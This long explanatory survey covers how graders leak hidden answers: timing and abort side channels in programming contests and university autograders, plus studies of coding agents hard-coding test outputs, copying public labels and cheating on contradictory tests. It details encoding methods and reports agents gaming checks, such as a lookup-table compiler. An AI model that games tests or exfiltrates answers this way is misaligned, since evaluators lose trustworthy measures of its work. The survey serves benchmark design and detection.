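Champine first tried this on a problem called Islands, whose answers are short lists of small numbers. The server gave times only for successful tests, so Champine had to start with a correct program, which took about 30 milliseconds per test. Champine then made the program pause for as many seconds as the first number in its answer. The published example, whose answer begins with 2, took 2.032 seconds. The other two tests took 4.045 and 7.037 seconds, so their answers began with 4 and 7. Champine used later submissions to get the second number, the third, and so on.

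The final program also had to tell the tests apart, and the first number of each input was enough to do this. These numbers were in the hundreds or thousands, too large for the program to pause one second per unit. With a pause of one millisecond per unit, ordinary variation in the running time could make the result wrong. Champine therefore sent each number in two steps. In one example, the first run took 854 milliseconds, and subtracting the program's usual 26 gave an estimate of 828. The next submission subtracted 828 from the number and paused one second for each unit left over. It took 4.024 seconds, so the number was 832.

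The finished Islands program was still about 5 milliseconds slower than the leader's. A harder problem, Invasion, left more room to reduce running time because its fastest program took about half a second.

The answers to Invasion were chains of text messages. Every message also appeared in the input, so Champine could send its position there instead of its text. The three tests had chains of 4, 19 and 501 messages. For the longest, Champine wrote a second program that submitted new code, read the time from the reply and prepared the next submission.

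At first this worked badly. Champine's solution took about 1.5 seconds on the longest test, and that time varied enough to spoil many of the readings. Some runs took 50 seconds, and a wrong reading could waste more than two minutes.

Champine fixed this by making the program wait, after solving the problem, until exactly five seconds after it had started. Only then did it begin the pause that carried the message, so it made no difference whether the solution took 1.4 seconds or 1.6. The remaining variation was a few milliseconds, which let Champine use steps of 10 milliseconds and usually read each position correctly the first time. With the server's enforced delay of ten seconds between submissions, each value took about 15 seconds, and all 501 took about two hours.

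The resulting program ran each test in 15 to 17 milliseconds, ten times faster than anyone else's. The organisers removed it from the leaderboard and announced that solutions with built-in answers could not win prizes. Champine supported the decision.

### Timing in university test systems

Universities run unfamiliar code on a larger scale, often on systems that lecturers built themselves. In *Real-World Study of the Security of Educational Test Systems*, Gast, Felix and colleagues examined 11 of these systems between October 2023 and February 2024. All were used in university courses with 57 to 770 students, and one of the researchers had set up one of the systems.

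Gast and colleagues found that student programs could signal through their running time on six of the eleven systems. Results for the other five were inconclusive, and they found no system that fully closed the channel. They tested the channel in detail on a system for a formal methods course, where an empty submission reliably took six seconds. They tried to extract an access token for GitLab, the platform that stored and tested the code. They assumed the token had 26 base64 characters, each with 64 possible values, and each run sent one character as a delay of up to 64 seconds.

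They report that sending a token takes between 156 seconds (26 runs of 6 seconds) and 1,820 seconds (26 runs of 70 seconds), with an average of about 988. An attacker could reduce the average to 494 seconds by splitting each character into two halves of three bits, with delays of 0 to 7 seconds, but this would take 52 runs instead of 26. Splitting is therefore useful when time is more tightly limited than submissions.

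A token can lead to answers. On a system for an introductory C course, student programs could read tokens for private repositories that held both the secret tests and the reference solutions. Using delays to steal the tokens would have been needlessly slow, because six of the 11 systems, including both of these, showed students whatever their programs printed, without filtering. The timing channel matters more on a system that filters its output. Gast and colleagues point out that filtering well is hard, since an attacker can disguise the secret in any encoding.

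### Aborts and long scores on CodeChef

Contestants have another use for small leaks when a contest problem has no perfect answer. In April 2018 the programming site CodeChef set an optimisation problem called CHEFPAR. Pandey's *CHEFPAR- Editorial* explains that contestants get a list of random numbers and add a limited amount to each so that their product leaves large remainders when divided by a list of primes. Better choices earn higher scores.

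CodeChef ran each program on 20 instances of the problem. Contestants saw a score for four of them, but for the 16 hidden instances they learned only how the run had ended, for example whether the program had aborted. According to a post in *Invitation to CodeChef April Long Challenge 2018!*, that was enough for one high-scoring contestant to work out some of the hidden instances' parameters and tune the program separately for each.

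Contestants could not have copied a whole hidden instance this way, because they had only 200 submissions and each instance held between 100 and 10,000 random numbers of up to a billion, or roughly 3,000 to 300,000 bits. But the program receives the full instance as input whenever it runs, so a contestant needs only enough information to tell the instances apart. The program can then identify each one and use the settings prepared for it.

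The structure of CHEFPAR made such settings valuable. In a reply to Pandey's editorial, a contestant called alexthelemon compared the task to choosing the seed of a random number generator. Small changes to the input scramble the remainders, so the best simple approach is to try as many choices as possible before time runs out. A contestant who can recognise an instance doesn't have to restart the search with each submission. The program could search a new range of seeds each time and abort only if it beat a set target, so the author would know which range to keep.

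Alexthelemon's formula gives a rough estimate of the gain. On a scale where a random choice averages 0 and a perfect one scores 100, the best choice that a Python program finds within its 20 seconds should score about 31 for the instances with 100 primes. If all 200 submissions continued the same search, the best choice should score about 36. This tuning would not improve the program's results on a new instance.

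The four visible instances leaked much more per submission, because CodeChef showed a score with about 16 digits. Few of those digits matter for the ranking, so a program can encode a message in the last digits by choosing between solutions of nearly equal quality. If it tries ten million solutions, it can expect to find about one whose score ends in the seven digits it wants, which carry about 23 bits.

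In *Suggestion for how to prevent reverse-engineering of challenge problems*, a contestant proposed a remedy that would keep most of the useful feedback. Contestants could still make 200 submissions, but would learn how the program ended on the hidden instances for only 20 submissions of their choice. The displayed time and memory would come only from the visible instances, which would not count towards the final score.

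The second half of the proposal is stronger because it makes everything learned from the long scores useless in the final ranking, whereas 20 reports on the hidden instances could still help someone recognise a few of them. Another contestant wanted CodeChef to generate the final tests, perhaps a hundred of them, only after the contest, which would also remove that risk. CodeChef had already cut the submission limit from 500 to 200. A reply under Pandey's editorial promised a trial of provisional tests that June.

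### How much each submission carries

The cases differ widely in how much one submission can send. For comparison, the table includes Forišek's function from 2006.

| Case | What the submitter sees | Bits per submission |
|---|---|---|
| Autoraider | Error message or ordinary page | 1 |
| CodeChef, hidden instances | How the program ended | 1 to 2 |
| University test system | Running time, in steps of 1 second | 6 |
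| Forišek's function | How the program ended, and its memory use | 7 |
| Game of Codes | Running time, in steps of 10 milliseconds | About 9 per test |
| CodeChef, visible instances | Score of about 16 digits | At most 53 |

The figure for Game of Codes assumes about 500 possible positions for each message. The last figure is the counting limit for 16 digits. A program that has to search for a suitable solution will fall well short of that limit.

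Each extra bit sent through a delay doubles the longest delay, because the program has to be able to send twice as many values. If Champine had tried to send two positions at once, the program would have needed about 251,000 different delays. In steps of 10 milliseconds, the longest would have been 42 minutes.

A narrow channel can do more damage than a wide one if the attacker needs little information. Autoraider could work with one bit at a time because the key had only 30 bits, whereas Champine needed about 4,500 bits for the longest test. On CodeChef, a few dozen bits could have made the hidden instances recognisable.

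### Machine-learning competitions that run code

Running contestants' code on hidden data stops them from labeling the test items by hand, which *Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019* (2020) lists as one of the advantages. Contestants can still recover labels from accuracy or log-loss scores. A program can sort the hidden images by a fixed property, such as a checksum, and return the predictions its author chose for each position. The scores then reveal the labels just as they would for an uploaded list.

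Crashes and running times can reveal facts about the data. In a DrivenData competition for programs that match photographs of whales, a contestant, _NQ, asked in *Competitors are known to probe. Is this legal?* about people who printed such facts to the log. The organisers replied that printing data was grounds for disqualification. According to a later post in the thread, this didn't settle the matter, because teams could learn the same things from timing. The post put the chance that several teams had already done so at 100%.

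The organisers allowed contestants to upload features they had computed in advance for the training images. A program that uses them runs faster on any test image that also appears in the training set. Suppose a new image takes 0.2 seconds and a training image almost no time. If a run over 10,000 images takes 1,400 seconds, about 7,000 of the images are new. The post said that a visible progress bar and the lack of a time limit also helped, and suggested that the organisers publish the proportions to the nearest 10%.

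This is the closest documented case of a timing leak in such a competition, but it rests on a contestant's inference, which the organisers did not confirm. The facts in question were proportions, such as the share of whales that were new, rather than individual labels. They could still help a team decide how readily its model should report an unknown whale. Towards Data Science's *Kaggle hacking* (2022) describes how a Kaggle entrant tested a simple hypothesis against a protected dataset. A program can do this by checking the hypothesis and crashing if it is false.

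Logs can carry much more information than any of these signals, since one line of 80 characters can hold more than 500 bits. Some organisers still return them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a research programme on detecting AI models with hidden malicious behaviour. The US standards institute NIST ran the teams' programs on secret data and sent each team its own logs and plots. The report doesn't describe any leak, and whether one was possible depends on how much of a program's own output reached the logs.

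### Closing the channels

Giving the same reply for every failure would break the Autoraider attack as written, because a crash and a wrong answer would look alike. The player could still use running time as a signal. The sandbox allowed each test 50 milliseconds, so on the next question a program could spend 40 milliseconds counting, and the player could check whether the reply came later than usual. Internet delays would make the difference harder to detect, but the player could repeat the measurement.

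Using a single message for all failures also makes honest errors hard to fix. A contributor to the fast.ai forum thread *Using my own helper script on kaggle kernels* says a program might fail on Kaggle's private data because it uses too much memory, takes too long, formats its result badly or has an error in the model. The contributor explains that Kaggle doesn't say which because the details would make probing easier. In *Pass smoke test but fail normal submission* on DrivenData, hl2659 asked for help with a program that worked in a small trial run but failed in the full one, with a log that stopped at the first command. The staff offered to send the error logs privately. This lets staff control what the program's author sees, but takes staff time for every failure.

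An organiser can reveal more about anything that happens before the program sees hidden data. *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build the server side of applications, let agents check their work against the hidden tests. Each check returned pass or fail and, for a failure, the stage where it occurred (build, startup or tests). The first two stages end before any hidden request arrives, so naming them reveals nothing about the requests. The model DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 7 of 56 tasks with these checks and 2 without them. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from naming the stage and how much from the pass-or-fail verdict.

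Trial runs on other data achieve something similar. The organisers of the 2019 medical challenge tried each program on a small part of the training set, where a crash couldn't reveal anything secret. When five participants' first submissions failed, the organisers let them resubmit, but checked by hand that they hadn't changed their models' parameters. *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (2023) describes a 2022 contest on detecting dividing cells in tumour images that allowed one trial a day for two weeks. The trial images came from four sources that were not in the final test set, so contestants would gain nothing by overfitting to them. However, trial data can't expose every fault, as hl2659 found.

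For Autoraider, running every test regardless of earlier results is a cleaner repair than merging the messages. The crash on question 2 would then occur whether or not the answer to question 1 was right, so neither the error message nor the running time would depend on the answer key. This repair takes some extra computing time, and it would not have stopped Champine, whose program signalled answers it had computed itself.

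Asking the questions in random order slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. The player's program can answer the questions already solved, guess on one unsolved question and crash on the rest. The ordinary page appears only if the guess is wrong and its question comes up before any that would cause a crash. With all 30 questions unsolved, a wrong guess produces the page about once in 30 attempts. The player could alternate guesses of "yes" and "no" until the page appears, and recover the key in roughly 900 submissions instead of 30.

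Drawing a new key for every upload would have stopped the attack, since the player could never combine two replies. Autoraider drew a new one only after a failed request for a grade. In a real course, the equivalent is to generate new inputs for each run and compute the answers with a reference solution. Gast and colleagues asked the people responsible for six of the university systems how serious various leaks would be. Where the test cases were already public and the system randomised the inputs, they said that reading the tests gave an attacker no advantage. Students could still learn what all the inputs have in common, such as their usual size. The method also needs a source of new problems, which the organisers of a whale competition can't generate.

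Running times are harder to deal with when speed is part of the contest. Gast and colleagues advise university staff to consider hiding them, since exact times inevitably leak information. Hiding the number is not quite enough, because students can often see when their result arrives and estimate the running time from that. Shrivastava proposes that a course server release only a restricted version of each score, but this leaves the same gap unless the server also controls when it replies. The server could hold every result until the time limit has passed, but then all students would have to wait that long, even if their programs finished quickly.

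Game of Codes could not hide running times without giving up its live ranking by speed. Rounding the times to whole seconds would have helped little, because Champine could have split each position into three parts, with delays of 0 to 7 seconds, and finished in three times as many submissions. Even without times, a program that can solve the problem can send one bit per submission by printing a right or a wrong answer. Sending the 501 positions this way would have taken about 4,500 submissions, or roughly 14 hours at the permitted rate. Timing the final programs on new inputs would have made the stolen answers useless, regardless of how they were leaked.

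Several organisers also rely on reading the code. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), a contest on predicting how well neural networks generalise, blocked internet access and allowed only a few submissions a day, partly to discourage reverse engineering. The organisers reserved the right to inspect the source code if they saw unusual behaviour. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) plans a similar combination, with compliance checks after the deadline. An inspector would easily notice a table of 501 built-in answers or a pause whose length depends on the input. The whale programs would be much harder to judge, because storing features is a legitimate way to make a program faster, and it reveals the same proportions whether or not the author meant to measure them.

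## Failure messages and coding agents

Champine spent about two hours inferring one test's answers from running times. When a unit test fails, the test runner often prints the expected answer immediately. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and revise their work, routinely use such messages to find out what to fix.

### What a failed test prints

Suppose an agent has to write a function that counts the working days from one date to another. One test calls it with Monday 2 March and Friday 6 March 2026. The agent's function leaves out the last day, so the test runner prints:

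```
working_days("2026-03-02", "2026-03-06")
returned: 4
expected: 5
```

Programmers call this kind of check an *assertion*. The message contains the input, the value the agent's function returned and the value the test expected. If every answer from 0 to 31 was equally likely beforehand, the expected value carries five bits of information, whereas a verdict of "fail" carries at most one. An agent that saw only the verdict, and had no idea what was wrong, would need about 16 more guesses on average to find the correct value, 5. If the expected value were a 60-character error message, guessing it would be hopeless, but the assertion would print it in full.

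A failure message that shows a test's input as well as its expected output gives a coding agent all it needs to add that test to a table of memorised results. CodeChef's contestants, by contrast, had to use up submissions just to tell the hidden instances apart.

*WatchPoint* (2026), which tests agents on web development, removes repeated messages and internal details from the test output before an agent's second attempt, but keeps the expected and received values. Each failed test usually takes 5 to 15 lines, and the output is limited to 3,000 characters. At 60 characters a line, that is room for three to ten failed tests.

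### One failure at a time

Many test runners stop at the first failure. If the working-days function has three tests, the agent might go through this loop:

| Run | First failing test | Returned | Expected | General repair | Special case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 6 March | 4 | 5 | Count the last day | Return 5 for these dates |
| 2 | 21 to 27 December | 5 | 4 | Leave out Christmas Day and other holidays | Return 4 for these dates |
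| 3 | 6 March back to 2 March | 0 | 5 | Swap dates given in reverse order | Return 5 for these dates |
| 4 | None | – | – | – | – |

Both sets of repairs pass all three tests. On a new test, from Monday 9 to Friday 13 March, the general version correctly returns 5, but the version with special cases returns 4 because its underlying code still leaves out the last day.

Stopping early slows the disclosure, since a runner that continued after each failure would have revealed all three answers in the first run. It doesn't prevent the disclosure, because each repair lets the next run reach a new failure. Even an agent that can't solve the problem can collect the answers by submitting a program that returns the known answers for inputs it has seen and nonsense for everything else. With 40 tests, this reveals every expected value in 40 runs, or in 14 if the runner stops after three failures. Shuffling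 the tests makes no difference, because the program passes the known ones and the first failure is always new. Stopping early therefore protects the later answers only if the agent runs out of attempts.

The general repairs also depend on information from the tests. The task didn't specify whether the last day counts, and a developer would want the agent to find out. But if a benchmark supplies such details from its hidden tests, its score may overstate how well the agent would do without them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends including details of hidden-test failures in the repair loop only when the agent will have equivalent feedback in real use. It also warns that a wrong expected value can push each revision further from correct behaviour.

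### Hard-coded answers in EvilGenie

*Hard-coding* means writing an expected value into a program as a special case. It is a form of *reward hacking*, in which an AI system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured how often coding agents do this on 154 difficult programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

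Each agent had ten minutes and a folder containing the problem, a solution template, a test script and a file of test cases. After a failure, the script printed the input, the program's output and the expected output, shortening any that were very long. It stopped at the first failure for three commercial agents, and after up to three failures in a separate comparison of models. However, the agents could also open the file of test cases and read all the answers, so the study's results on hard-coding don't show whether agents took the answers from the messages or from the file.

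Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The three commercial agents hard-coded answers much more often on those:

| Agent | Sound tests (145 problems) | Faulty tests (9 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 2 |

One of the faulty problems asks for any pair of numbers that meets a certain condition. In one test case, any positive integer followed by 1 is a correct answer, but the test accepts only 20250126 followed by 1. An agent can't derive 20250126 from the problem, so it has to copy the number from somewhere to pass. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that hard-coding is arguably a reasonable response to such a test.

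On the problems with sound tests, Claude Code hard-coded only a few of the answers each time, and some of the resulting programs still failed visible tests. It may have picked up values one by one from failure messages, since reading the file would have given it all of them. It may also have read the file and then changed course, because it often went on to attempt a real solution.

Claude Code more often wrote what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, on 20.7% of the problems with sound tests. One such program solved small cases by trying every possibility and printed 0 for all larger ones, with a comment that most large test cases probably had the answer 0. A program like this relies on a guess about the tests rather than a copied answer. All these rates are for 2025 models on single-file contest problems.

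In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the expected values in tests so that the tests contradicted the written task, and told the agents to follow the task. Any program that passed must therefore have cheated. When they altered one test in each task from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks. It cheated on 2.9% of contest problems.

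Zhong and colleagues also tested the effect of repeated feedback on the SWE-bench tasks. Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average pass rate on the original tests from 80% to 83%. It also raised the cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. The agents could read and edit the test files in both conditions, so the increase in cheating doesn't measure the value of the leaked information. The researchers suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. Hiding the test files reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original tasks.

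### Visible tests and held-out tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' results on visible and held-out tests for 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests, which the agents could read and run, mostly check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine features that the written task already requires. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a held-out test joins them, groups the rows and filters the groups.

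The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their pass rates on the held-out tests were often much lower. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the gap between the two rates. For Claude Code, the gap averaged 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the method used to search for better programs.

The gap grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues estimated that, at the 90th percentile, it rose by 27 or 28 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, though the fit is loose (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

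The most dramatic case was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. A Codex agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" computed a short code from the text of each input program, looked it up in the table and produced a program that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search method kept the table because its visible score was higher.

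The agent could read the test programs, and GCC computed the outputs, so the agent had not inferred those answers from feedback. The visible score affected only which of the two programs was kept.

Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't handle columns from joined tables. This is reward hacking only in a loose sense, since an honest programmer could make the same mistake.

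Results from a compiler built outside the study also suggest that the gap partly reflects differences between the two sets of tests. An AI model wrote this compiler under human supervision, using a different collection of tests, with none from SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests but only 83.3% of the held-out ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. Feedback from the visible tests could not have caused this 14.5-point gap.

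### Public labels and user pressure

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied agents that build machine-learning models for a user who looks only at the score. They adapted 34 tasks, mostly from Kaggle competitions, and split the data into training, public and private parts. The agent had the public labels in its workspace and its instructions mentioned them, while the private labels stayed hidden. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one.

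The researchers ran 13 models three times on each task, or 1,326 runs in all. A run counted as exploitative if the agent used the public labels as a shortcut in at least one round. This happened in 403 runs, and at least once on every task. The rates varied widely between models:

| Models | Exploitative runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 91.2% |
| All four GPT models | 61.0% |
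| All five Claude models | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% |

The totals imply that DeepSeek R1 and the three Llama models accounted for only about 15 of the 403 runs. Models that did better on the private data tended to exploit the public labels more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. The GPT models mostly copied the labels into their predictions, while the Claude models more often trained on them.

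A smaller experiment varied the tone of the user's messages. It used four of the models on three tasks, with one run for each combination, so each row of the table describes 12 runs:

| Pressure | Exploited by round 5 | Average first exploitative round |
|---|---|---|
| Low ("Nice improvement") | 25.0% | 19.67 |
| Medium | 58.3% | 8.17 |
| High (the default) | 75.0% | 4.08 |
| Very high, with swearing | 41.7% | 12.17 |

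Exploitation came earlier as pressure rose from low to high, but not when the user swore. With only 12 runs per row, that reversal could be due to chance.

An explicit rule had a larger effect. The default instructions were to improve the score while respecting the task, and they did not forbid using the public labels. All 12 runs were exploitative. Telling the agents to treat the labels as part of a held-out test reduced the rate to 75%. Forbidding them to use the labels for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to 8.3%, or one run in 12. Some of the behaviour may therefore have come from unclear instructions rather than a willingness to break rules.

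In one run with the held-out wording, Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that it should not train on the labels, but then copied them into its predictions. The task was to locate characters in images of old Japanese texts, and the model scored 1.00 on the public data and 0.01 on the private data.

The agents in this study could read the answers, so they had no reason to infer them from scores. The score reports kept up the pressure to improve, but an agent could have copied every label in the first round without receiving a single report.

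The same distinction applies to Jain's study of SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful solutions, mostly from the public web or the project's saved history. In another case, an agent obtained hidden test files and hard-coded the text of an expected error message. A failure message could have revealed the same text, but this agent got it from the files.

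### Repairing code with a test or a verdict

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) varied how much information a model received while repairing code. The study used 449 bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. For each one, one system proposed a change to the code and another wrote a test based on the report or request. The benchmark's own tests stayed hidden. The study counted a change as overfitted if it passed the generated test but failed the hidden tests or broke something that had worked before.

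With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the proposed changes passed the generated test on the first try, and 50 of those (21.8%) were overfitted. The model then tried to repair the other 220, with up to 15 attempts each. Another 22 passed, but 14 of these were overfitted, which raised the overfitted share of all passing changes to 25.5%. With GPT-4o, the share rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

The researchers then repeated the repairs with less information. The table shows how many changes passed the generated test after repair, and how many of those were overfitted:

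| What the model saw | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: passed | Overfitted | GPT-4o: passed | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and debugging details | 22 | 14 | 22 | 13 |
| Debugging details | 18 | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| Pass or fail only | 14 | 8 | 16 | 11 |

With less information, fewer changes passed the generated test. The overfitted share stayed between 57% and 73%, and the numbers are too small to show whether it changed. A pass/fail verdict alone can still lead to overfitting because the system makes repeated attempts and keeps one that passes, whether or not it fixes the bug.

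This is one of the few experiments on coding agents that directly compare detailed and coarsened feedback, but it doesn't measure a leak of the benchmark's answers, because the model was responding to a generated test. In a separate trial, Ahmed and colleagues showed the models the benchmark's hidden tests. Claude resolved only about three percentage points more of the issues, and 5.8% of the changes that passed those tests broke something else. For these older models, knowing the expected result was often not enough to produce the right code.

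### Truthful and neutral feedback

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the Discovery Certification Protocol, a procedure for checking what an AI research agent's result depended on. One stage randomises the feedback given to pairs of fresh runs, which start from the same saved point with the same model, tools and remaining budget. One run in each pair receives truthful results from its own experiments, while the other receives neutral replies with no measurements that would point it towards the answer. The researchers then compare how often the two kinds of run reach a target score.

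They applied this stage to four tasks, with 30 pairs each:

| Task | Reached target, truthful | Reached target, neutral | 99% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a database | 30 | 0 | 64 to 100 points |
| Tuning a simulated catalyst | 30 | 0 | 64 to 100 points |
| Yacht data | 9 | 0 | −8 to 57 points |
| Radar data | 16 | 0 | 9 to 78 points |

The first two tasks passed the protocol's test for a feedback effect. The other two were inconclusive, partly because the protocol required the lower end of the interval to be at least 30 points.

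The comparison shows how much receiving true measurements changes the chance of reaching the target, but not how much of that change comes from leaking or hard-coding test answers. In the yacht and radar tasks, the agent had to fill in a table showing how well 16 versions of a machine-learning model performed. It knew two values from the start, chose eight more to measure and predicted the other six. With truthful feedback, the evaluator copied the eight measurements into the final table, so half the table was correct regardless of what the agent had understood.

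Ning and colleagues measured how much the inserted measurements and the agent's predictions each contributed to the score of the original yacht run, which had set the target. Inserting the measurements raised the score from 0 to 0.30, and the agent's predictions raised it to 0.77. The predictions show that the agent had learned something general from the feedback. The agent was also allowed to use the measurements in this task, whereas a benchmark's expected outputs are supposed to stay secret.

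### Detecting hard-coded answers

Held-out tests are the most obvious way to detect hard-coding. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues held out 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. Fourteen programs passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. On inspection, seven were reward hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

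The held-out tests also missed some cases. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every held-out test because the problem's test cases were too similar. Programs with only a few hard-coded answers sometimes failed the visible tests too, so they looked like ordinary failures. But no hard-coded program passed every visible and held-out test on the problems with sound tests.

Language models that read the finished code did better. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors as judges, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no cases. Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added very little to these judgements. But the result is based on only 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking, and human reviewers mainly checked programs that one of the automatic methods had flagged, so they would probably have overlooked a case that every method missed.

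Each of these three judges missed two or three cases on the faulty problems. The judges had not seen the tests, so a program that returned a wrong value to satisfy a wrong test looked like an honest mistake. A third method, checking whether the agent edited the test files, detects tampering but not hard-coding.

Cheating is harder to detect in larger programs. In ImpossibleBench, model judges detected 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks, where the code spans many files. In *Chasing the Public Score*, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 197 of 214 rounds. It missed 15 cases of exploitation and raised two false alarms, so the true number of exploitative runs may be higher than 403.

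Changing the inputs is a more targeted check. A tester can move the dates in the working-days example forward by a week with no holidays, and the answer should stay the same. For SpecBench's memorised compiler, adding a comment to a test program would be enough. The program would still do the same thing, but the compiler would no longer find its text in the table. A changed input exposes a special case only if the general code gets the new input wrong, but if the general code is right, the special case is harmless.

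Changed inputs and held-out tests are unreliable checks if the forbidden information also helps on new data. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a model that predicts flight delays. The agents could read the labels of an evaluation set but weren't allowed to train on them. Ten of 312 runs broke the data rules, either by training on the labels or by calculating statistics from the flights they were supposed to predict. Those ten included the seven runs that scored highest on a held-out set of a million flights.

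The runs that trained on the evaluation labels scored between 0.786 and 0.829, compared with 0.770 for the best run that followed the rules. The extra labels came from the same year as the held-out flights, so they made the model better at predicting those flights, and runs that broke the rule would have been rewarded with higher held-out scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violation by tracing how every finished program used the data and then reading each suspicious one.

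### Isolating the effect of the message

Most of the agents in these studies could open the tests or labels directly, so the high rates of cheating are weak evidence about failure messages. None of these studies kept the answers out of the agent's reach, varied only the detail of the failure message, and counted how many answers the agent copied.

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) compared different feedback on problems from the 2026 IOI, with a limit of 50 submissions per problem. The model GPT-OSS-120B reached an expected 334.6 points when it revised its programs using the official judge's feedback. It reached 385.5, enough for a gold medal, when a second model called ARBITER diagnosed the faults. ARBITER had no access to the hidden tests and searched for its own inputs that would break the program, so its diagnoses were useful without disclosing any official answers. The comparison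 changed the source of the feedback as well as its detail, because ARBITER also contributed its own reasoning about the problem.

A cleaner experiment would keep the tests outside the agent's environment, as SplitBench does, and block access to the web and project history. It would use the same model, tasks and number of test runs throughout, and assign each run at random to one of four kinds of feedback:

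| Feedback | What the agent could learn |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing from the grader |
| Pass or fail | Whether the whole program is right |
| Failing input and returned value | Which case is wrong |
| Failing input, returned value and expected value | The answer to that case |

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* already uses the first arrangement, in which the grader runs in a separate container and receives only the agent's saved code. Comparing the last two conditions would show the effect of including the expected value.

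An experimenter could identify copying by including in each task one marked test with an arbitrary expected value, such as a six-digit number that contradicts the written instructions. ImpossibleBench uses contradictory tests in a similar way, but here the agent could learn the number only from a failure message. A program that returned it would almost certainly have copied it. The experimenter would exclude the marked test from the score, then run every program on held-out tests. Held-out scores should improve if the agent used the messages to correct a misunderstanding, but not if it only added special cases.

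The marked tests would also reduce the number of runs the experiment needs. In EvilGenie, the three commercial agents hard-coded answers in about 1% of their attempts at problems with sound tests. Reliably distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 independent runs in each condition. If the marked tests raised the rates to 5% with one kind of feedback and 15% with another, about 140 runs in each condition would be enough.

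## Choosing how much feedback to give and how often

An organiser can limit how many bits of feedback each contestant receives. Suppose the answer key holds 1,000 bits, one for each yes/no answer, and each contestant may make five submissions a day for 60 days, or 300 in all. If the grader returns the exact number of correct answers, each reply carries at most 9.97 bits, so a contestant can receive up to about 2,990 bits, more than the answer key holds. If it returns only pass or fail, a contestant can receive at most 300 bits.

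Exact counts are therefore enough to recover the whole key in practice. The coin-weighing scheme for 1,025 labels takes 256 submissions, so a contestant could finish on the 52nd day. Pass/fail verdicts are not enough, because 300 of them have at most 2³⁰⁰ possible outcomes and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible keys. A contestant who starts with no knowledge of the key has at most a 1 in 2⁷⁰⁰ chance of recovering all of it, whatever method they use.

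Pass-or-fail verdicts can still reveal part of the answer key, depending on the pass mark. If 500 correct answers are enough to pass, a contestant can find a submission exactly on the boundary in about a dozen queries. Changing one prediction at a time then reveals one label per query, as with a rounded score. By the end, the contestant knows about 290 labels and can expect to score about 64% by guessing the others. With a pass mark of 900, a contestant who starts from random guesses would never get near the boundary, so every verdict would be "fail".

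The feedback budget must also account for what contestants already know. A contestant whose model is right on 90% of the items has about 470 bits left to learn, more than 300 verdicts can provide. At 95%, only about 286 bits remain, so the counting limit no longer rules out recovering every answer. A budget that was safe when a benchmark was new may therefore become unsafe as models improve.

Preventing overfitting requires a stricter limit on feedback than protecting the answer key does. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, proves that the possible gap between a measured score and the true one grows roughly with √(*k*/*N*), where *k* is the number of bits of feedback and *N* is the number of test items. Replacing verdicts with exact counts multiplies the bits by ten, which makes the possible gap about three times as large. Gallego also proves that a suitably designed search can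 inflate its score using only one bit per round, indicating whether the new version beat the old one.

To keep the feedback from exact counts below 1,000 bits, the organiser could allow only 100 submissions over the 60 days. Those submissions could still reveal about 270 labels through coin weighing.

### Extra accounts and shared findings

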